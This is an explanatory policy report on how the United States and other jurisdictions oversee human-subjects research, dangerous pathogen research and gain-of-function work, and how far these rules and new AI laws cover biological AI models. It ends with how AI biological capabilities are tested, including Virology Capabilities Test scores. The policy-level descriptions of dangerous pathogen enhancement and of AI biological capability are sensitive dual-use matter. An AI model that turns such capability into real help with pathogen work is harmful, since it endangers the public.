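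University boards have conflicts of interest too, because universities want research funding and board members may have ties to industry. In a survey that Eric Campbell and colleagues published in 2015, which GAO cites, 25% of academic board members with conflicts said they had voted on studies where they had a conflict. Federal rules forbid this, but they do not require boards to manage the conflicts of the organisations that run them. Many boards do so voluntarily. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample, for instance, barred people who worked on the business side from serving as reviewers.

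Another change has made the quality of each board more important. Since 2020, most multi-site studies supported by the health department have had to use a single IRB. This saves time and prevents boards at different sites from making contradictory demands, but if the single board misses a danger, no second board will have a chance to catch it.

### Do IRBs prevent harm?

Nobody knows how much harm IRBs prevent. If a board makes a researcher drop a risky procedure, nobody can count the injuries it might have caused. If a trial ends without injuries, the credit may belong to the board, the researchers, the sponsor or luck. Reviewed trials are also hard to compare fairly with unreviewed ones, because the rules require review for nearly all of the riskiest trials. The burden of review is much easier to measure, since anyone can count the weeks a study waits for approval.

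The health department's inspector general recommended work on performance measures in 1998, but 25 years later GAO still found no validated measure of how well IRBs protect people. Officials revising the Common Rule considered a central database of injuries and other adverse events in trials, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that it would give valid comparisons.

Some experts have suggested sending the same mock study to many boards to see which ethical problems each notices. This would resemble GAO's 2009 test with a larger sample, so it could show how much boards differ, but not how many injuries they prevent. In October 2024 the FDA and OHRP held a public meeting where experts discussed four ways to measure boards' effectiveness. By December 2025 the health department had not adopted any new way to measure it.

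## How does review of dangerous pathogen research work, and how well?

IRBs protect the people who take part in a study. Other rules address the risk that a pathogen could infect laboratory staff, escape, or be used to start an epidemic deliberately. The United States added these rules one at a time over about 50 years, and a single experiment can fall under all of them.

| Layer | What it controls | Who checks? | What force does it have? |
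|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Equipment and working practices | The laboratory and its safety staff | Advisory, unless a funder or regulator insists on them |
| Institutional biosafety committee (IBC) | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | A local committee | Condition of NIH funding |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins | The health and agriculture departments | Law, whoever pays for the work |
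| Dual-use review | Experiments whose results could cause serious harm | The institution and the funding agency, with a new federal review body planned | Condition of federal funding |

### Containment and local committees

Biosafety levels are sets of precautions, numbered from 1 to 4. Level 1 suits microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. The levels come from a manual that NIH publishes with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit of how the health department reviews work with pathogens, describes the manual as advisory, although it has become the country's main biosafety guide. A biosafety level determines the precautions for an experiment, but not whether the experiment should be done.

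An institution that receives NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that scientists have altered or made) must have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). The NIH Guidelines, which date from the 1970s, require the committee to have at least five members, two of whom have no other connection to the institution. An institutional review board (IRB) needs only one such member. GAO found that the committees at the health department's own laboratories check whether the researcher has chosen the right containment level and whether the facilities, practices and training match it. NIH officials told GAO that the agency would not fund an outside proposal without approval from the institution's committee.

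The Guidelines cover genetically modified organisms but not natural pathogens, which can be far more dangerous. Some institutions ask their IBCs to review work with natural pathogens anyway.

In August 2026 NIH proposed a new biosafety policy to replace the Guidelines, and took comments on the draft until 19 October. According to NIH's comparison of the two (2026), the draft would cover natural agents that cause human disease, toxins, prions and most genetically modified organisms, wherever the work could endanger human health. Institutions would have to give NIH a written assurance that they will comply, and NIH would have to approve it every four years. At present institutions only register their committees and update the details annually. NIH also wants to reduce the administrative burden on low-risk research.

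The draft would also change what institutions have to report. They now have 30 days to tell NIH about "significant" problems and accidents, and must report some exposures immediately. The draft would require them to report any incident at levels 3 and 4, any confirmed or potential infection acquired in a laboratory, and any release that could endanger the community. It would also introduce standard forms for incident reports and committee minutes. Institutions have had to post IBC minutes online since June 2025, so a common format would make it much easier for outsiders to compare how committees handle similar experiments.

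The new policy would still be a condition of NIH funding. A private laboratory that takes no NIH money could ignore it.

### Select agents

The Federal Select Agent Program is different because its rules are law. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to the health of people, animals or plants. University, company and government laboratories must all register before they can possess, use or transfer one. Federal inspectors visit the laboratories, and the FBI screens the people who will have access to the agents. Certain experiments need advance approval from the programme, whose annual report gives the number approved and denied, according to GAO.

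A researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory in 2006, and the university did not report the infection until a watchdog group pressed it for records the next year. The CDC suspended all of the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. The case shows that regulators can enforce the select agent rules, but also that they relied heavily on the university to report its own accidents.

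The programme applies only to agents on its list, so officials have to anticipate a danger before they can regulate it. The health department added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses in November 2021, nearly two years after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

### Research that others could misuse

Review of dual-use research goes back to the National Research Council's 2004 Fink Report, which recommended reviewing "experiments of concern". A federal advisory board then helped to establish the term "dual-use research of concern" (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*). A 2012 policy told federal agencies to look for such research in the work they funded. A 2014 policy extended this duty to institutions, which had to set up an institutional review entity (IRE) if they did research with any of 15 listed agents and toxins.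 Later in 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. A 2017 framework introduced a special review, above the level of the funding agency, for work that would enhance potential pandemic pathogens. In 2024 the White House combined the three policies into one, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump rescinded it by executive order. NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June it suspended funding for existing projects. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed its own deadline for a replacement policy, which came out in July 2026.

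### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, in the United States or abroad. It also restricts research in other countries, including a ban on all funding for work involving countries or organisations "of concern".

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

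- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent or making a vaccine less effective;
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

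The work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system. Harm from dangerous information can also count. An IRB, by contrast, should not consider what others might later do with a study's results.

A footnote places the creation of mirror organisms in the first category. These organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in known life. Scientists have warned that existing organisms would have no immune defences against them, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter.

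Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of agents. The new policy can apply to any biological agent, so a researcher cannot avoid review by choosing an unlisted pathogen. But it requires someone to predict what each experiment will do.

That prediction matters most for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences for society. The government can fund this work only after a review to make sure it will not become the prohibited kind. Under the U.S. Government policy, an outcome is a real possibility if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figure for a "non-trivial" likelihood or a "substantial" risk, though the difference between them can decide whether a project is eligible for funding.

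### How a project gets through review

Suppose a university virologist wants federal money to study how a virus becomes resistant to a new drug. Before applying, the virologist must decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. The university must confirm that the attestation is correct, and an official it has designated as its contact for such research must certify that the application is truthful.

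If the project might qualify, the virologist and the university's IRE analyse its risks and benefits before submitting the application. The IRE must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to review such work, and none may have a conflict of interest. The U.S. Government policy encourages universities to include local residents and IBC members but does not require it. An IRE can therefore consist entirely of the applicant's colleagues and, unlike an IRB, does not need a non-scientist. It also helps the applicant prepare the analysis it is supposed to examine.

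The funding agency then checks the attestation and looks for dangerous work that the applicant missed. If it is seriously considering the project, it asks the virologist and the IRE for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiments out of the prohibited category. It must also describe safeguards, such as limits on who can enter the laboratory, better cybersecurity or a warning to journals before the researchers submit a paper. Even good safeguards cannot make a prohibited experiment eligible.

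The agency passes these documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to be officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement, and none may have a conflict of interest. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 days in urgent cases. CITI Program, which trains research staff in compliance, reads the policy as leaving the final decision to the funding agency. The panel would be independent of the applicant but less clearly independent of the government, since the funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it.

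If the project receives funding, the IRE checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan. If the risk increases, the researchers should stop and report to the IRE and the agency. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

Most applicants will presumably attest that their work raises no such concerns, so the effectiveness of review depends heavily on whether they are right. Under the U.S. Government policy, the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum. An audit rate anywhere near 25% would be much more demanding than the sparse federal inspections of IRBs.

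A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Mondaq's law-firm analysis, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, adds that false certifications could expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money obtained dishonestly. Researchers can also lose funding if they fail to recognise that their work has unexpectedly become dangerous. This gives them a strong reason to report projects they are unsure about, but it could also lead them to avoid useful research close to what the rules restrict.

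Private laboratories remain largely outside the system. The U.S. Government policy "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures, and warns that not doing so could affect their eligibility for federal money later. Institutions that already take federal money must report each year on any privately funded work in these categories. Stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at every American institution would take new legislation. Purely computational research is also mostly exempt from the prohibition.

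### Is the new system running?

The review body was due to be set up by 18 October 2026. The policy gives two deadlines for agencies' guidance, 17 November in one place and 16 January 2027 in another. In early December there was no clear public sign of the body or the guidance, although the government may have set up the body without announcing it.

The delay matters because the old suspension continues until both are in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, said that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until NIH had its own requirements. Some have been on hold since mid-2025, so far with no end date, although the policy promises an answer in about 90 days.

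Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their IREs, but it is unclear which universities need one. CITI Program notes that one section of the policy refers to institutions whose federally funded research could be dangerous, while another refers to every institution with federal life-sciences funding. In September, two biosafety specialists, David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, asked colleagues to comment on a white paper about what the federal guidance should contain, according to the Pandora Report.

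### What did earlier reviews achieve?

GAO reports that by July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to the special review that began in 2017. Three went ahead after researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding. For two of the projects, the reviewers recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but concluded that no safer method could feasibly answer the same scientific question.

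All four projects that reached the reviewers therefore either changed or went without funding, which suggests that the reviewers did not approve applications automatically. But they could examine only what NIH chose to send them. NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by the dual-use policies. Most of that work would not have made a pathogen more dangerous, so the difference is not a count of missed cases.

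Scientists may also have dropped some risky experiments before they reached the special review. A committee at the NIH institute that funds most infectious-disease research could let applicants choose whether to go to the special review, remove the work that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. A scientist in a hurry had good reason to remove the work. Such removals may have made research safer, but the count of four does not include them.

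In 2023 GAO recommended that the health department standardise the terms it used to decide which projects needed the special review, and tell the public more about who the reviewers were and how they applied their criteria. The department had done neither by December 2025. GAO also repeated an older recommendation for a single federal body to assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but no such body existed. Federal departments had acted on all but nine of the 58 recommendations that GAO had made on pathogen research over a decade, though those nine included some of the most important.

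Secrecy makes it harder to judge the rest of the system. The health department told other parts of the government what its dual-use reviews had found and how researchers had reduced the risks, but did not publish this information. FDA officials told GAO that their agency had never refused funding or approval to a pathogen project because of its risks. Without more detail, outsiders can't tell whether the projects were all safe, whether researchers fixed the problems beforehand, or whether the reviewers were too lenient.

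The record of harm is just as hard to interpret. In the literature it reviewed, GAO found no illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. One of the eight experts it interviewed believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, but the other seven identified no definite case. Counting accidents is therefore a poor way to judge how well the reviews worked, because there are no agreed cases and the one disputed case is a pandemic that killed millions of people.

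### Accidents at regulated laboratories

Laboratories subject to these rules have had accidents of a more ordinary kind. In 2014 a laboratory at the CDC, which helps run the Select Agent Program, sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less protected rooms without properly killing the bacteria. Dozens of employees may have been exposed to live anthrax. A year later it emerged that Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, had been making a similar mistake for more than a decade, sending live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories and contractors. Neither incident caused any known infections.

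In both cases, laboratory staff believed a routine procedure had worked when it hadn't. A committee reviewing a research plan can ask how staff will kill the pathogen in a sample, but somebody has to test whether the method works. Inspections and incident reports are therefore at least as important as advance approval.

Britain's system relies less on research funders. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, enforces the rules on dangerous human pathogens at universities, companies and government laboratories. A laboratory must notify HSE before it first works with such pathogens. It also needs HSE's consent before it begins higher-risk work with genetically modified organisms, and a licence to handle certain animal pathogens. HSE can order dangerous work to stop and prosecute those responsible.

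These powers cover the privately funded work that American policy leaves out, but a licence does not guarantee safety. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in Surrey, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The government research institute and the private vaccine company that shared the site were both licensed. The environment department licensed and inspected the laboratories, and was also a major customer for the institute's research. An official review led by Sir Bill Callaghan recommended moving regulation to HSE, so that a department that depended on a laboratory's work would not also inspect it. HSE took over the inspections the following year.

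### Would two institutions reach the same decision?

American policy leaves much of the first judgement to individual researchers and institutions, and people who do this work have doubted that they would all reach the same conclusions. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop on the 2024 policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the policy's aims but found the text long, repetitive and vague about important terms. One called it "very open to interpretation", and another feared that two institutions would apply the same rules quite differently.

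The participants also complained that the policy brought extra work without extra money, and that funding agencies had not explained what inspections would involve. Because the policy covered only federally funded research, some feared that risky work would move to places with weaker oversight.

These predictions came from people the organisers had invited and concerned a policy that never took full effect, so they cannot show how often institutions actually disagreed. But research on laboratories gives the worry some support. Gillum and colleagues cite a finding by Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey that high-status principal investigators often resist safety requirements, which leads to uneven compliance. A biosafety officer may find it hard to stop a famous professor who brings in large grants.

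The 2026 policy could make decisions more consistent because a single federal body would review all the potentially dangerous projects that agencies were considering funding. But researchers and their universities still decide first which projects count as potentially dangerous, and the definitions they use require judgement. The random audits would help most at this first step, because they could reveal whether one university routinely flags experiments that another calls harmless.

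### The dispute over the 2026 policy

Many scientists think the new policy goes too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy's broad definitions of several categories of research and said that shutting down this research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, argued that the government should invest in safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect, prevent and treat disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar concerns among specialists in infectious disease and biosafety.

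Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defended the policy in the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders should all be accountable for assessing the risks (quoted in Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or of countermeasures against biological weapons.

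The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, also welcomed it. He pointed out that most of the seven outcomes were already in the Fink Report, so scientists had had more than 20 years to get used to the idea. He approved of reviewing uncertain cases individually, because no list could cover everything researchers might try.

Supporters and critics disagree partly about what the research has achieved. Two well-known studies published in 2012 showed that a modified bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters say such work tells health officials which natural mutations to watch for. Critics reply that nobody knows whether a mutation found in a laboratory will ever appear in nature. Seven of the eight experts who spoke to GAO said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of the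 seven thought the advances were only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments.

Scientists also disagree about whether safer methods would be adequate. Some propose using less hazardous stand-ins for dangerous pathogens, but many virologists reply that stand-ins can behave differently in the respects that matter, such as how well a virus infects cells. Reviewers in the 2017 process found no feasible safer method for two of the four projects, which is a little evidence for the virologists' view. But an experiment can be too dangerous to do even if it is the only way to answer a question.

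How much useful research the policy stops will depend heavily on how agencies interpret it. Scientists routinely alter viruses to learn how they infect cells or resist drugs, and much of that work could involve one of the seven outcomes. The condition about serious consequences for society is supposed to separate that work from experiments that could start a pandemic. Most virologists may notice little beyond extra paperwork if agencies apply the condition narrowly, but the microbiologists' fears will look justified if agencies decide that any conceivable disaster meets it.

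## Do existing review rules and laws cover AI models?

American rules for reviewing biological research mostly do not cover AI models, because they apply to work with people, pathogens and genetic material. Some newer AI laws require the largest developers to address biological risk, but these developers assess the risk themselves and do not need anyone's permission to release a model.

### Research done on a computer

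The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research covers computational work in one paragraph. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers build new models or use them to "design novel forms of biological agents". The only exception is work that involves an "entity of concern", such as research in a country that the government has listed.

The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent in a way that would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. A federally funded team could therefore use a model to design a virus that evades vaccines without breaking the policy's prohibition. If the team then asked for money to build the virus, the proposal would face review or be ineligible. CITI Program interprets the policy the same way.

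The policy's definition of life-sciences research includes genomics and bioinformatics, so computational biologists who want a grant to train a genome model would presumably have to make the same written attestation as virologists. But they could truthfully answer that they are not doing dangerous gain-of-function research, because that research has to be done "with a biological agent", such as a microbe or a toxin.

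There is a reasonable argument for starting review when a design reaches the laboratory. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology described computer designs as hypotheses that become a worry only when someone turns them into physical agents. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that it is nearly impossible to predict how a design will perform in the laboratory. A committee that reviewed designs before laboratory testing would therefore have to guess which ones posed a risk.

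This argument is stronger for a single design than for a model. A published model can produce any number of designs for anyone who downloads it, including people in laboratories that no American agency funds. A review that starts when someone plans to build a biological agent comes too late to affect the model's release.

The U.S. government's 2024 *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP*, which never took full effect, went slightly further. It encouraged institutions to oversee computational research that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. The institution would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results responsibly. This guidance applied whoever paid for the work, but it was voluntary, so its disappearance removed no obligation.

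Under the 2026 policy, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is instead to convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology, including in silico research. The paragraph that creates the group sets no deadline for its first meeting and gives it no power to examine a particular model or delay a release, so Nextgov's description of it as a new oversight body overstates its authority.

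Some institutions review computational work anyway, but they have to work out the criteria for themselves. Jim Brase of the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that the laboratory was extending its dual-use reviews to computational research, but lacked the tools and policies to make consistent decisions about releasing data and models. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy that builds, funds and hosts biological models, wrote its own risk framework with help from outside experts. Its representative, Girish Patangay, said that "we're new to this space".

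### Human subjects and biological material

Training a model on published genomes involves no human subjects, so an institutional review board (IRB) has no role. If the developers used identifiable patient data, a board might have to check how they protected patients' privacy, but not whether someone could later misuse the model.

As a result, a trial of whether a chatbot helps novices do laboratory work may need a board's approval because it has human subjects, even though releasing the same chatbot to millions of people does not.

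Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) are similarly limited because they review work with physical molecules, not sequences stored in files. The researchers who built bacteriophages from Evo's designs worked with synthetic DNA, so their laboratory work could need a committee's approval, but releasing Evo's weights did not. NIH's draft biosafety policy would cover more hazards, but only physical ones.

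Rules that depend on federal grants may also fail to cover a company that trains a model with investors' money. In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, Batalis (2024) found that only the Federal Select Agent Program, among the main federal mechanisms, applies regardless of federal funding. That programme regulates the agents themselves, and a company can own a model that designs toxins without possessing any toxins.

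Ordering the DNA is usually one more possible point for a check between the design and the finished agent. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the government's new screening policy applies to federally funded science. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to cover everyone else. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of a June 2026 open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to Nextgov.

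### The EU's AI Act

The European Union imposes the most demanding legal duty. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The duty took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026.

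Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't follow the Code must still obey the Act and prove their compliance another way.

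The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The company has to work through several steps:

- It describes scenarios in which the model contributes to harm.
- It tests the model, making at least as much effort to draw out dangerous capabilities as a realistic attacker would.
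- It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, although it may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.
- It compares the result with criteria that it has set in advance, leaving a safety margin.
- It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report justifying its decision before the model goes on the market.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. But the company writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them. In that respect the Code resembles the developers' own frameworks, except that a regulator sees the reasoning and can challenge it.

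The Code also requires testing by outside evaluators who have no financial dependence on the company. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A company can skip outside testing if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also go ahead without outside testing if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, provided that it takes the extra uncertainty into account. This second exception could matter in biology, where evaluators need to understand both AI and dangerous pathogens.

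If the Commission disagrees with a company, it can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But a company does not need the Commission's approval, so a model goes on sale unless officials intervene, whereas a study that requires IRB approval cannot begin until the board grants it.

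Officials therefore need enough people to notice problems quickly. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A company that gives incorrect or incomplete answers can face a fine, and the office can follow up with its own evaluation.

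### Why biological models fall outside the Act

These duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

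*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies these criteria to ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the two larger ones are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

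ESM3 performs many tasks within protein science, but it does not write human language. The Commission's guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example outside the definition. Qureshi and colleagues concluded that the Act does not appear to meaningfully regulate ESM3.

The Act itself could be read the other way. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and enough varied training should count as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. An annex on systemic risk also mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission could use its existing powers to designate ESM3 as a systemic risk, although it would first have to accept that the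 model is general-purpose.

Whether it should is less clear. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they relied on its documentation and did not test the model. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

A biological model can still be assessed indirectly, because the Code tells companies to consider the tools that a general-purpose model can use, including other AI models. If a chatbot can operate a protein-design program, the chatbot's developer should assess the combination, even though the program's developer has no such duty.

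### American AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

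A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses such risks. Before it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment and describe any role outside evaluators played. It chooses the tests and thresholds itself and does not have to use outside evaluators. The state can fine a developer that does not follow its own framework, so the published commitments have some legal force. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

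New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Faster reporting would help officials respond to an incident, but it does not give them a say in whether a model is released.

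Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much this helps will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework without assessing whether the framework's biological threshold was sensible. Annual audits are also infrequent for companies that release new models every few months.

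The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The deadlines do not include a specific test of biological risk, and because the accord is voluntary, it gives the auditors no legal power to stop a release.

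### Three models under the rules

Suppose a frontier company with billions of dollars in revenue releases a new general-purpose model in Europe and the United States. It must assess the model's biological risk under the EU's AI Act, and if it follows the Code, it must usually use outside evaluators. It must also publish a summary under California's law. The American rules on pathogen research do not apply to the model, but they could apply to the company if it took federal life-sciences money and planned to make a dangerous agent in a laboratory, for instance to test one of the model's designs.

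Suppose a university group uses a federal grant to train a genome model on public data and publishes the weights. The group may have to attest that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, but no IRB or IBC has to approve it. The model does not write human language, so it probably falls outside the EU's definition, and it is too small for the state laws to cover. The group can publish the weights without anyone testing whether the model can design a dangerous virus. If another federally funded laboratory later wants to build one of the model's designs, that laboratory may need a review, but the university cannot recall the model.

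A start-up that sells access to a protein-design model has even fewer obligations if it takes no federal money. It does not have to make the attestation, and the government only encourages it to adopt similar procedures. Accepting a federal life-sciences grant would change this, because the 2026 policy counts companies as research institutions. The start-up would then have to check all its life-sciences research against the policy's definitions, including work funded by its investors. Even then, it could release the model without a biological risk assessment.

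| Rule | Frontier company's general-purpose model | University's genome model with open weights | Start-up's protein-design model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review of biological research | No rule applies to the model | Attestation with the grant application, but no review of the model | No rule applies |
| EU AI Act | Company must assess biological risk | Probably no rule applies | Probably no rule applies |
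| State AI laws | Company must publish its framework and, in Illinois from 2028, undergo audits | No rule applies | No rule applies |
| White House accord | Outside auditor, if the company is one of the six | No commitment | No commitment |
| Whose approval does the developer need before release? | Nobody's | Nobody's | Nobody's |

The AI laws apply to models based on computing power, revenue and the ability to use language. These criteria are easy to check but don't reliably indicate biological danger. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years. Lowering that threshold to cover small biological models would bring in many more ordinary chatbots, and a genome model would still be excluded because it doesn't meet the language criterion.

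## How are the biological capabilities of AI models tested?

The laws that cover AI models largely let developers choose which biology tests to run. Developers and outside testers mostly use four methods: written questions, design tasks for AI agents, open-ended probing by experts, and trials that compare people with and without access to a model. The trials come closest to what an attacker would have to do, but they are the slowest. Nearly all of this testing concerns general-purpose models. Biological AI models need different tests, few of which exist.

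### Question sets

The best-known question set in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio uses to test new models. Its 322 questions concern practical laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment failed, and some include images. They cover methods that could be used for good or harm but leave out openly hazardous material.

Each question comes with a list of statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking all the true ones and none of the false ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% even on questions matched to their own specialities.

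| Test-taker | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on their own specialities | 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | June 2026 | About 54% |
| Beam, on the text-only questions | November 2026 | 52% |

The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The score for Beam, another language model, comes from its developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and isn't directly comparable with the others because it excludes questions with images. Beam tied with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro for third place among 13 models.

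A model first beat the median virologist in February 2024, and GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Later models can score higher, but the percentage of virologists they outscore can't rise any further, so that comparison no longer measures improvement.

A test is saturated when it no longer separates models, most clearly when every leading model gets nearly full marks. The best scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are still not much above half marks, but the leading scores are now close together and rose by only about ten points between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores alone don't show whether models are improving slowly at this kind of virology or the remaining questions are unusually hard or flawed.

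An easy test is most useful when a model fails it. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through that work, so the assessor can stop there. When every new model passes, the test is saturated and no longer provides that reassurance, though passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. SecureBio publishes its scores on a public dashboard, partly to detect saturation.

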